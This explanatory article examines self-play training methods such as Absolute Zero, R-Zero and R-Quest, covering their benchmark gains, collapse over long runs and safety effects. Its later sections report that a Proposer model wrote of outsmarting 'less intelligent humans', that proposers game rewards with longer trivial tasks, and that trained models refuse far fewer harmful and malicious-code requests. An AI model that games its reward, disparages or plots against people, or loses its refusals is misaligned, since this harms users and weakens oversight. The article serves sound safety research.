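| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 0% | +13.3 |
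| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% | +19.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | +6.7 |

Qwen2.5-7B's training data clearly included many of the AMC and MATH-500 questions. The Coder model belongs to the same family, and its training data probably included them too, although Wu and colleagues didn't test that model.

But AZR also improved on Minerva and AIME 2025, which show little sign of leakage. The Coder model's largest gain was on Minerva. The plain model gained 13.2 points on Minerva and 10.0 on AIME 2025, an average of 11.6, which is slightly more than its average over all six mathematics benchmarks. Leakage therefore can't be the main source of AZR's gain in mathematics. However, the completion test detects only word-for-word recall, and a model might have memorized an answer without the exact wording of the question.

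To rule out leakage, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. These results are encouraging for AZR because its deduction tasks also use new problems and base the reward on the true result. But 16 attempts are far fewer than 256, so the experiment doesn't show that the model went beyond what it could already do.

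### Which AZR results are in doubt?

None of this undermines the claim that AZR can do without human-written questions. Starting from the same base model, AZR did about as well without such questions as SimpleRL-Zoo did with them. Even if both methods mainly draw out existing ability, AZR shows that a model can do this with questions it writes itself. Leakage doesn't much affect the comparison with rivals, because AZR and its rivals all started from Qwen2.5 models. If anything, leakage favours Oat-Zero, which started from the mathematics model with the highest completion rates.

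The explanations for AZR's gains are less certain. The AZR team attributes the Coder model's success to its skill with code, which may "amplify" reasoning. The Coder model began 3.6 points behind the plain model in mathematics and finished 0.7 ahead. A simpler possibility is that further training on code had hidden some of its mathematical ability and AZR brought it back. The final mathematics scores fit this explanation well. The two AZR models reached 38.4 and 39.1, SimpleRL-Zoo reached 38.5, and Alibaba's Instruct model reached 37.0. These four models were trained from Qwen2.5-7B in quite different ways, yet they scored within about two points of one another, as one would expect if pretraining had determined their level.

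The larger gains in larger models are ambiguous in the same way, because the 14-billion-parameter Coder model's low starting score in mathematics may have been below its actual ability.

However, not all practice draws out this ability. AceCoder started from the same Coder model but gained much less in mathematics. The choice of task types in AZR also changed scores by several points. Something about these exercises helps, even if they only teach the model to reason carefully in writing before it answers.

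Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, but in some ways this is the cleanest result. The model shows almost no sign of having memorised the benchmarks, and in Shao and colleagues' experiments useless rewards generally did nothing for Llama models or made them worse. AZR improved it in both coding and mathematics, so the reward probably taught it something. However, Llama began with only 3.4 points in mathematics, so learning to lay out an answer could account for much of the rise to 6.8. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also reports that random rewards can bring out dormant abilities in Llama-3.1-8B too.

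### The experiment that would separate the two

A good test would start with a newly generated family of problems, each of which the base model fails to solve in, for example, 1,000 attempts. The base model's true success rate on any one of these problems is then very likely below 0.3%. If AZR training raised that rate to 50%, "drawing out" would no longer be a useful description of what the training did.

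The test also needs a control in which researchers repeat the AZR run with the same prompts and kinds of task, but reward the Solver at random or for format alone. Any gain that remained would come from the set-up and the base model, not from rewarding correct answers. *Spurious Rewards*, in its summary for the 2026 ICML conference, recommends such controls for reinforcement learning methods in general.

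Chae and colleagues did part of this experiment when they compared AZR with its base models over many attempts, as described earlier. AZR had no lead in that comparison, which is evidence against large new abilities on the benchmarks they used, HumanEval+, MBPP+ and AIME. But these benchmarks consist of existing human-written problems, many of which the base models can already solve, so they leave little room to detect a new ability.

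Chae and colleagues also offer a proof that AZR can't go beyond its base model. They describe training as multiplying the probability of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a weight:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,w_t(y,x)}{Z_t(x)},$$

where $Z_t(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the weight. This is correct but rules out very little, because a language model gives every possible response some probability above zero, however small. A second version of the proof covers responses that are merely very improbable, and limits how fast their total probability can grow in one step. Even a limit of 5% per step would allow growth of almost forty-billion-fold over 500 steps.

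The formula also treats each prompt separately, leaving out the weights that all prompts share. AZR never trains on benchmark questions, so its gains on them must come from those shared weights. The proof therefore can't settle the question, which needs an experiment.

Neither *Absolute Zero* nor Chae and colleagues' study includes a coin-toss control or a family of problems that the base model can't solve. The Manufactoria experiment shows that using such a family is feasible, but its training problems came from the same family as the test. AZR would have to reach such problems on its own, and it could do so only through a series of easier ones, because its Proposer gets no reward for a task that the Solver never solves.

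## Can the loop keep going, and does it work outside code?

A diagram in *Absolute Zero* shows a model proposing tasks, solving them and learning from both, a process that, according to the caption, "can be repeated indefinitely". Wired's article on AZR, *AI Models Are Starting to Learn by Asking Themselves Questions* (2026), raises the possibility that such methods could take models beyond what people can teach them. Zilong Zheng, one of the AZR researchers, told the magazine, "Once we have that it's kind of a way to reach superintelligence."

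A model can always write another Python program, so the loop never has to stop, but AZR's own runs are too short to show whether the model would keep learning. A 500-round run produces at most 96,000 new tasks, about a fifth as many as the human-made problems in PRIME-Zero's training set. The 3-billion-parameter model levelled off after about 200 rounds on tests resembling its training tasks, but the two larger Coder models didn't. Later researchers ran similar loops until performance fell, which gives better evidence.

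### R-Zero's early peak

R-Zero's problem writer and Solver start as copies of one base model and take turns training. In each round, the problem writer trains for five steps against a frozen Solver. The Solver then trains for 15 steps on the new problems, with its own majority answer to each problem treated as correct.

Huang and colleagues ran four such rounds on three sizes of Qwen3 and averaged the scores over mathematics benchmarks:

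| Parameters | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain comes in the first round. All three models' scores later decline but stay well above where they started. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models decline later, but the evidence is weak because the clear drops are only two or three points and the smallest model's decline in round 2 is 0.2.

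As the problems got harder, the majority answers used as the answer key became less accurate. In samples from the first three rounds, they were right 79%, 69% and 63% of the time, judged against GPT-4o's answers. In a second check, which used Gemini, accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 71% to 42% over four rounds. Huang told VentureBeat that this decline is a fundamental problem for models that train themselves.

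Wrong answers can't be the whole explanation, however. In round 3, the answer keys of all three models were about half right. The largest model still improved in that round, while the two smaller ones got worse even though their keys were slightly more accurate. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on its own output also narrows what a model produces and amplifies its biases.

AZR uses the same weights to set and solve problems, so the single-model version of R-Zero is the closer comparison. That version's score peaked after one round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth, only 1.3 points above the untrained model. By then, its majority-vote answers were right about a third of the time.

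A loop that soon peaks can still help prepare a model for ordinary training. When Huang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on human-labelled problems alone, it scored 49.0. With two rounds of R-Zero first, it scored 51.3, but with three rounds it scored only 49.6. An 8-billion-parameter model gained more, scoring 53.2 without R-Zero and 56.8 with three rounds first.

### What went wrong over ten rounds

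Four rounds were too few to show how far the score could fall. In *Questioning the Questions* (2026), posted in October, Li, Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero for ten rounds on the 4-billion-parameter model. In their tests, the untrained model scored 46.2. R-Zero raised the score to 49.1 in round 3, but by round 10 it had fallen to 34.6, which is 11.6 points below the untrained model.

Li and colleagues found two faults in the problems. The first was that many had no proper answer, because they left out a condition or contradicted themselves. The researchers used GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, to check 200 problems from each round. It classified 76.5% as valid in round 1 and 39.5% in round 5.

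R-Zero's difficulty filter, which its developers expected to remove bad problems, made this worse. Only 27.6% of the problems that passed the filter in round 5 were valid, probably because it keeps problems on which the Solver's answers partly disagree, and problems without a right answer reliably produce disagreement. The problem writer's reward has the same weakness, because it falls once the Solver masters a valid problem but can stay high indefinitely for an invalid one that keeps splitting the answers.

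To test whether invalid problems harm training, Li and colleagues trained the same base model on two versions of a set of 1,273 problems. Both contained the same 766 valid problems. The other 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them in the second. The model scored 46.5 with the original set and 49.9 with the repaired one. Invalid problems therefore seem to cancel most of the benefit of the valid ones, although the repairs may also have passed on some of the stronger model's skill.

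The second fault was repetition that the penalty missed. In a sample from round 5, three kinds of problem made up 59.5% of the training set. R-Zero's repetition penalty depends only on wording, so changing the symbols or phrasing of a problem can hide the repetition. The software split the most common kind into 22 groups. If 44 problems in a batch of 200 were really the same exercise, each would lose 0.22 from its reward if they were grouped together, but only 0.01 if they were split into 22 groups of two.

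### R-Quest's remedy

Li and colleagues' system, R-Quest, tackles both faults by having models judge the problems. Before the loop begins, they train the Solver to answer valid problems and to return the word "INVALID" for broken ones:

$$R_{\text{init}} = \mathbb{1}[a=a^*]-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[a=\text{INVALID and } a^*\neq\text{INVALID}].$$

Here $a$ is the Solver's response and $a^*$ is the reference, which is either a number or "INVALID". The second term penalises the Solver for rejecting a good problem, since it could otherwise score well by rejecting any problem it was unsure about.

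The Solver examines each new problem nine times, and the problem writer loses reward if most of the responses reject the problem. A frozen copy of the base model then compares the problem with eight others from the batch and cancels its reward if any of them is essentially the same exercise. If a share $p$ of the batch repeats a problem, that problem passes with a probability of about $(1-p)^8$, which is 43% when $p$ is 0.1 and 6% when $p$ is 0.3. Common exercises therefore earn much less reward on average than rare ones.

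This stopped the collapse. All ten rounds scored above R-Zero's best, and the last scored 51.9, 17.3 points above R-Zero in the same round. From round 4 on, at least 94.5% of the problems were valid.

But R-Quest mostly kept its early gains rather than adding to them. Its best score in the first five rounds was 51.6, and the next five added only 0.3 points. Its answer key also remained poor. By round 10, its majority answers to valid problems were right 55% of the time, compared with 2% for R-Zero.

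R-Quest also depends on outside help. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the problems used to train the Solver to recognise invalid ones, and a tenth of the Solver's training data in each round comes from that labelled set. Before the loop began, training on these labels raised the Solver's mathematics score only from 46.2 to 47.1, so they can't directly account for most of the later gain. But because R-Quest uses them, it isn't evidence that a model can keep such a loop stable entirely by itself.

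### Would a code executor prevent these failures?

AZR runs every program before posing the question, so it avoids the first fault almost entirely. The main exception is the messages in induction tasks, which it doesn't check. The answer key also stays accurate as tasks get harder.

An executor will accept any number of variations on the same program, so it doesn't prevent repetition. AZR's reward does discourage it, because the Proposer stops earning a reward for a repeated exercise once the Solver masters it. But the Proposer can get around this by making the exercise longer, as with the chains of additions described earlier.

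An executor also doesn't widen the range of subjects the model practices. The model could train on a million correct tasks about lists of integers and learn nothing about geometry or reading a contract.

Li and colleagues' ablations suggest that invalid problems do more harm than repeated ones. When they removed the check for invalid problems but kept the check for repeats, performance eventually collapsed. When they removed only the check for repeats, performance declined mildly and stayed above the base model's score. AZR is closer to the second version, so a long AZR run might stall or slip rather than collapse. This is only an analogy, because both versions still used majority answers.

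The direct evidence on AZR is less encouraging. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed six self-training methods, including AZR and R-Zero, for 15 rounds on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. All six improved, levelled off and then declined, which suggests that accurate answers aren't enough to keep a model improving. But the researchers measured the decline on mathematics problems, which AZR doesn't practise, and each of their rounds probably involved much more training than the single update in a standard AZR round. So the result doesn't show when a decline would begin in a standard AZR run.

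In a basic R-Zero loop, the model's single-attempt accuracy on 500 mathematics problems kept out of training peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The share of problems it solved within eight attempts also fell, from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions it found per problem dropped by almost half. The model was therefore losing solutions it could once find, as well as becoming less reliable.

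Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, ran small experiments with AZR's three task types. They too describe a Solver that got worse and a Proposer whose programs collapsed into a few patterns. They also say AZR's Proposer tends to write trivial programs that return their input. That probably refers to the abandoned experiment with composite programs, and would be misleading as a description of the final system.

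### Can a closed loop learn anything new?

Wang and colleagues argue that loops decline because they run out of new material. To measure this, they train a very small language model on the questions and answers from one round, then see how much worse it predicts those from the next. If $\bar\ell(D)$ is the small model's average prediction loss on a set of text $D$, the "learnable information gain" of round $t$ is

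$$C_t=\bar\ell(D_t)-\bar\ell(D_{t-1}),$$

with both losses computed by the model trained on round $t-1$. If that model fits its round perfectly, this equals

$$C_t=\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,P_{t-1})+H(P_t)-H(P_{t-1}),$$

where $P_t$ is the distribution of text in round $t$ and $H$ is its entropy, or variety. The first term measures how far the new material differs from the old, and the other two measure the change in variety.

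In all six methods, the gain dropped close to zero between one and four rounds before accuracy peaked, which makes the drop a useful warning that the peak is near. Stopping each run once the gain had stayed low for two rounds raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, within one percentage point of the accuracy from stopping at the best possible time.

The measure is less convincing as an explanation of the decline. It rewards unfamiliar text even if the text teaches nothing, so a page of random characters would score very highly. Its terms can also cancel out, so a round of new but more uniform material could have a gain of zero even though the model had plenty to learn from it.

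There is a more general argument that a closed loop must run dry, based on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let $M$ be some unknown fact about the world, $X$ everything a system starts with, and $Y$ whatever the system computes from $X$. Then

$$I(M;Y)\le I(M;X),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Computation can't add information about $M$ that was missing at the start. For AZR, $X$ includes the base model's weights and the behaviour of Python. If these reveal nothing about a newly discovered drug, then no number of Python exercises will tell the model how the drug works.

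Wei and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment about a person who can interact only with a Python interpreter. The person could learn every detail of the language, but not what programmers have learned from building real software, because that knowledge doesn't follow from Python's rules.

The theorem still leaves a lot of room for improvement. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) notes that more computation can make existing information easier to reach without creating any. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them can take an enormous amount of work. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, but AlphaZero still had to play a vast number of games to learn to play well.

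Liu and colleagues express this with a result about one-way permutations, functions that are easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Let $X$ be a random input of $n$ bits and $Y$ the output. For an observer with limited computing power,

$$H_{\text{poly}}(X\mid Y)-H_{\text{poly}}(Y\mid X)\ge c\log n,$$

where $H_{\text{poly}}$ is the uncertainty that remains for such an observer and $c$ is a constant. Working backwards leaves more uncertainty than working forwards. With unlimited computing power, both uncertainties would be zero, because each output comes from exactly one input.

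AZR's abduction tasks exploit this asymmetry. The executor needs little compute to produce the output, while the Solver has the harder task of finding an input that gives that output. Useful tasks are hard to reverse but have some structure the Solver can learn. A true one-way function would be useless for training because the Solver could find no pattern in it.

So the theory limits what a closed loop can learn about the world, but it doesn't stop the loop from improving a model's reasoning. AZR also has practical limits. Its model has a fixed number of parameters and a maximum response length, so it can't solve tasks that need more of either. Liu and colleagues recommend giving a model more parameters and more room to reason as training continues, and letting it seek out new material.

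Liu and colleagues also tried to measure how much reusable structure AZR's tasks contain, by recording how much a model has to learn before it predicts them well. Induction tasks contained much more than deduction or abduction tasks, which fits the large benefit of induction in AZR's ablations. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount fluctuated sharply instead of growing. They caution that the measure is new and that a model may not need all the structure the measure detects.

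Zheng's route to superintelligence may still work in subjects where a computer can check the answers. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength that way in three board games. But a Go player always has to play better to beat an equal opponent, whereas AZR's Proposer can earn its reward just by setting longer sums. To go far beyond its base model, a loop needs something that keeps it producing new kinds of problem. R-Quest, the steadiest of these loops so far, has mainly avoided getting worse.

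### Gains on questions outside code

AZR's benefits do reach beyond code and mathematics. Huang and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks of general reasoning, which include questions from hundreds of academic subjects. The averages were:

| Base model | Untrained | AZR | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.3 | 29.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0 | 34.4 | 34.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 7.5 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
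| OctoThinker-8B | 11.7 | 18.4 | 23.0 |

AZR improved all four models, and it beat R-Zero on the smaller OctoThinker model, which comes from the Llama family. Part of the large gain on that model may come from learning to answer in the expected format. Before training, it scored 10.9% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, which is about what it would get by guessing.

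R-Zero can also practise on other subjects directly, but this made little difference. When Huang and colleagues removed the instruction to write only mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved by about half a point in both mathematics and general reasoning, and the 4-billion-parameter one did slightly worse.

### Bugs in real software

Systems that go beyond short Python functions need another way to check answers. The best-tested alternative is the test suite of a real software project. Wei and colleagues used it in Self-play SWE-RL, which the Wired article cites as one sign that large laboratories are taking up the idea. The model receives a working copy of a project without a list of known bugs or instructions for running the tests. It explores the code, works out how to test it, and plants a bug. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug, so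 that the bug goes undetected like a real one that no test covers.

Software then checks the bug by running the tests. Enough tests must pass on the original code, and some of these must fail once the bug is added. If the bug involves several files, repairing each file alone must make at least one failing test pass, which shows that every change contributes to the bug. The Solver gets the original versions of the weakened tests and must change the code until they pass.

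To prevent cheating, the system also restores the original test files before grading a repair, so the Solver gains nothing by editing them. It deletes the project's history too, because the Solver could look up the original code there.

Wei and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta in this way. Its success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also stayed ahead of the same model trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests from the same projects. This comparison is stronger evidence for self-set tasks than most of AZR's, because both versions started from the same model and practised on the same software.

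The loop still uses human work, because people wrote the projects' code and tests. This is also the system's main advantage over AZR, since each new project adds knowledge that Python's rules don't contain.

Rewarding bugs of suitable difficulty mattered little here too, since a version that gave every valid bug the same reward did almost as well. The system turns failed repairs into new bugs only once for each original bug, because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

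### Documents, searches and videos

Other systems get their answers from documents. SPICE, introduced in 2025, draws its questions from a large collection of texts, and Wei and colleagues report that it improves general reasoning more than methods without such a source. Liu and colleagues object that a fixed collection eventually becomes another closed loop. They would rather the model look for documents that address its current mistakes.

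*SCOPE* (2026) explains why hiding the document helps. One role writes a task from a document and another writes a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. The Solver sees only the task and has to find the missing information by searching. If $G$ is the rubric, $d$ the document and $q$ the task, the loop has something to teach when

$$I(G;d\mid q)=H(G\mid q)-H(G\mid q,d)>0,$$

which means that the document reveals something about the rubric that the task alone doesn't. A task that gives away its whole rubric would score zero. The formula doesn't establish that the rubric is correct, though, and a document can itself be wrong.

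*Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model to answer questions by searching for information. The Proposer writes questions that take different numbers of searches to answer, and the search system supplies the facts. This gives the model access to knowledge missing from its weights, but it doesn't seem to keep the model improving over long runs. Liu and colleagues list Dr. Zero with R-Zero among the systems whose performance peaked early and then declined.

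*Tempo-Zero* (October 2026), which trains models to reason about videos, keeps a mechanical check but gives the model more freedom in how it asks questions. Each task comes with a standard question and a fixed criterion for the correct answer. The Proposer rewrites the question and invents wrong options to suit the Solver's current ability. A program screens the result, and the criterion still determines the right answer. The paper acknowledges that freely worded questions can be ambiguous or give the answer away. AZR's induction messages carry the same risk.

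### Could a model judge the answers instead?

Many jobs have no test suite or document with the answer. Wired suggests that AZR's approach might one day extend to agents that browse the web or do office chores, perhaps with a model judging whether the agent's actions were correct. Researchers are already building loops, including *J-Zero* (2026), that have a judge as a third role.

Replacing the executor with a judge removes AZR's main protection, a Python interpreter that doesn't share the Solver's errors. A judge with the same weights as the Solver probably does share them, so it could reinforce them much as majority voting does. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), which uses a separate neural network to score conversations, acknowledges that the method's performance can't rise much beyond the quality of that network's judgement.

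R-Quest suggests how accurate a trained judge might be. After ten rounds, its Solver rejected 86% of the invalid problems in a test set, compared with at most 26% for R-Zero's. The R-Quest Solver's accuracy averaged over valid and invalid problems was 73%, so it accepted only about 60% of the valid ones. The loop works despite these errors because R-Quest uses the judge mainly to screen problems, and throwing away a good problem wastes only a little computation. A judge of actions with the same error rates would do far more damage, because it would reward about one in seven bad actions and penalise about four in ten good ones.

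Many office tasks don't need a judge for every part. A program can check that a meeting is in the right calendar at the right time, even if it can't tell whether the invitation was polite. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that practising the checkable part can help a lot. They had no reliable way to automatically check any bug reports their model might write in ordinary language, so it practised only on bugs defined by tests. It still improved on benchmarks that describe problems in ordinary language.

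## Does training on self-set tasks make a model less safe?

Independent tests have found that models comply with more harmful requests after AZR training than before it. It is less clear whether the self-set tasks cause this, because other kinds of training can have the same effect. The AZR researchers warned instead about a few strange sentences that one model wrote during training.

### The "uh-oh moment"

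At step 132 of the run that began with Llama-3.1-8B, the model was planning a new task as Proposer and set out to design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" that would keep its peers and "machine learning models such as Snippi" guessing. It wrote that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

*Absolute Zero* calls this the "uh-oh moment". It mentions several worrying passages from the Llama model but prints only this one, without the program that followed. The researchers took the passages as a sign that the method still needs human oversight, and they say they did not address how to manage self-improving systems safely.

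AZR's training gives some reason for concern because the score ignores the wording of the reasoning. If the program that followed the remark about less intelligent humans scored well, training also made that remark slightly more probable.

But the passage also reads like a puzzle-setter showing off. The prompt asked for an I.Q. test, and the Proposer is rewarded for problems that often stump a language model, so "outsmarting intelligent machines" fairly describes its job. The model's only addition to this was the mention of less intelligent humans. "Snippi" seems to be an invention, perhaps suggested by "snippet", which appears many times in the prompt. The model was also the weakest of the six.

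The second reading seems much more likely, but one passage isn't enough to confirm it. The most useful evidence would be a count of such remarks before and after training. AZR fills its first buffers by giving the untrained model the same prompts, so if untrained Llama produces them just as often, training didn't cause them. Researchers could also remove the I.Q. test from the prompt and see whether the remarks stop. It would be more worrying if the trained model wrote contemptuously about people in unrelated conversations, or if its boastful remarks came before programs that tried to tamper with files. The AZR team released its code, models and logs, so other researchers could check much of this.

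### Do trained models comply with more harmful requests?

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four of the released AZR models and the Qwen2.5 models they started from. They used three general sets of harmful requests: HarmBench (400 requests), HEx-PHI (300) and SALAD-Bench (about 21,300). They also gave the Coder models the 160 requests for malicious code in RedCode-Gen. The first three columns show the percentage of responses that a judge model considered safe, and the last shows the percentage of requests refused.

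| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 results got worse. Some drops are small enough to be chance, such as the 7-billion-parameter base model's drop on HEx-PHI, which amounts to eight requests. The SALAD-Bench drops are far too large to be chance, given the number of requests.

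The first three benchmarks can count a muddled, unhelpful answer as safe. Some of the decline may therefore come from models that always tried to comply and now do it more competently. These models would still be more dangerous, even though they had not become less cautious.

RedCode-Gen avoids this problem by counting only clear refusals, and it shows the largest change. The smaller Coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and one afterwards. AZR's scoring may explain the drop, because it penalises proposals and induction answers that contain no program. The model therefore gets 500 rounds of practice at producing code whenever asked.

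Shao and colleagues also repeated the training on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. Safety declined gradually throughout training.

These results are limited because the starting models were not finished assistants. They already gave harmful responses to about a third of the HarmBench requests, so they had little deliberate safety training to lose. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) tested three small assistant models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They trained each for 500 steps with AZR's method and, separately, with EVOL-RL, a self-training method for mathematics. The models refused 96–99% of 520 harmful requests before training and about 70–75% afterwards, with most of the fall in the first 200 steps.

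### Would human-written tasks do the same?

Neither study shows whether training on self-set tasks makes a model less safe. Shao and colleagues compared each AZR model only with the model it started from, and Liu and colleagues compared two methods of self-training.

The best evidence that human-written tasks are safer to train on comes from Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They gave five sets of harmful requests to models trained with RLVR on mathematics and coding problems written by humans. Two of AZR's rivals, SimpleRL-Zoo and CodeR1, were among the models tested. After the training, the models' safety was unchanged or improved.

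They also offer a theoretical reason. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best model for a prompt $x$ chooses each line of reasoning $r$ with probability

$$p^*(r\mid x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)\,e^{g_x(r)/\beta},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before training and $g_x(r)$ is the chance that $r$ leads to a correct answer. Training therefore favours reasoning that succeeds. If success has no statistical connection with safety, the model's average safety stays the same.

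This argument doesn't apply to AZR, which has no KL penalty. Like Chae and colleagues' proof about the limits of self-play, it also leaves out the weights that all prompts share, so it can't show how training on mathematics affects the response to a harmful request. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theory.

Other work suggests that training on ordinary tasks can also make a model less safe. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after harmless training in mathematics or coding, produce reasoning that leads them to comply with harmful requests.

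Shao and colleagues found something similar when they looked for the cause of AZR's decline. They examined the tasks and solutions from a run with the 7-billion-parameter Coder model and found only harmless coding exercises. They then trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, while AZR's fell to 63.5%. Imitation lowered the score more than twice as much as AZR's training did, using the same kind of material, so the training method seems to matter a great deal, whoever wrote the tasks.

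A model can refuse less often even when its weights stay fixed. In another of their experiments, a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model kept notes on strategies that had worked in earlier software tasks. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of the RedCode-Gen requests, down from 99.4%.

Researchers could easily compare the two kinds of training directly by running the same safety tests on SimpleRL-Zoo and one of the AZR models, since both started from Qwen2.5-7B and are publicly available. For now, there is good evidence that AZR training makes models less cautious, but only indirect evidence that training on human-written tasks would do less harm.

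### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a short round of safety training after AZR has finished. Shao and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter base model, and its HarmBench score rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, just below the original 64.0%. They call this partially effective, but the improvement is 13 requests out of 400, which could be chance. Safety training can also undo some of AZR's benefit by weakening the model's reasoning, an effect that *SAVeR²* (2026) describes as especially severe for reasoning models.

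A second option is to penalise unsafe responses during self-training. Liu and colleagues added a neural network that scores safety, which slowed the loss of refusals but reduced the gains in ability. This approach also brings back the kind of learned judge that AZR's code executor was meant to avoid.

They got better results by protecting the parts of the model that seem to produce refusals. A separate tool, called a transcoder, breaks the model's internal activity into many small features. The researchers picked out the features that contributed most to refusing harmful requests, between 1.2% and 1.8% of the total. They then changed the training update to

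$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(g_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,g_{\text{anchor}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_{\text{task}}$ is the usual direction of improvement and $g_{\text{anchor}}$ is the direction that would move the protected features further from their original activity. A larger $\lambda$ protects them more strongly.

With this change, the models kept refusing more than 95% of harmful requests and improved as much at their tasks as they did without it. The method also continued to work in a test of up to 5,000 steps. The main drawback is that the models also refused some harmless requests, though fewer than 18%. This rate rises steeply as $\lambda$ increases, and the paper gives two different values for the setting it used, 0.1 and 0.8, so the trade-off is hard to judge.

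The protected features are also only part of what makes a model refuse. When the researchers switched them off in the Llama model, it still refused 48.7% of harmful requests, down from 96.2%. The method can preserve only the caution a model already has, and AZR normally starts from a base model, which has little.

Self-play could also teach safety directly. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) uses three roles to train models for safety, but notes that balancing safety and usefulness is still difficult.

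### Who reviews the curriculum?

Developers can read a fixed dataset before training begins, but AZR writes its tasks during training and trains on them in the same round. If it began to practise something undesirable, nobody would have approved it in advance. Shao and colleagues list this loss of control over the data as one of the features that distinguish self-training from ordinary fine-tuning.

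One reply is that AZR's tasks are unusually easy to inspect. The buffers store each task as a short, readable program with its input and output, which anyone can rerun. This is an advantage over systems that learn from long, messy interactions with websites or people.

The number of tasks makes them hard to review. At the pace of the 7-billion-parameter run, a reviewer would have about two seconds for each one. People could still read a sample, and software could screen the rest. They would need to check the logs as well as the buffers. The buffers don't keep the Proposer's reasoning, so an audit of the stored tasks alone would have missed the "uh-oh moment".

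More importantly, it would probably have missed the loss of refusals too, since the tasks Shao and colleagues examined were harmless. Testing the model during training is a better safeguard. Running all 400 HarmBench requests every ten rounds would add only about 2% to the number of responses AZR can generate in that time. If safety dropped, developers could stop the run and go back to an earlier version of the model. Shao and colleagues recommend testing safety before each update takes effect, keeping permanent records of changes, and having a tested way to reverse them.

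### Running programs that a model wrote

AZR also carries a more ordinary risk, because it runs large amounts of code that nobody has read. A faulty program could accidentally delete files or use up a machine's memory.

The list of forbidden modules offers limited protection, as explained earlier. *Absolute Zero* describes applying it to proposed tasks but doesn't mention applying it to the programs the Solver writes. The executor may run 576 of these per round, from nine attempts at each of 64 induction tasks.

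Shao and colleagues built their own executor from an existing Python tool, but they recommend E2B, an outside service that runs code in isolated environments away from the training machines. A destructive program would then damage only a temporary environment. They also recommend strict limits on processor time, memory, network access and files for any system that runs its own code. Network access matters most if the model can write working malware, because malware that can reach other computers can do harm outside the sandbox.
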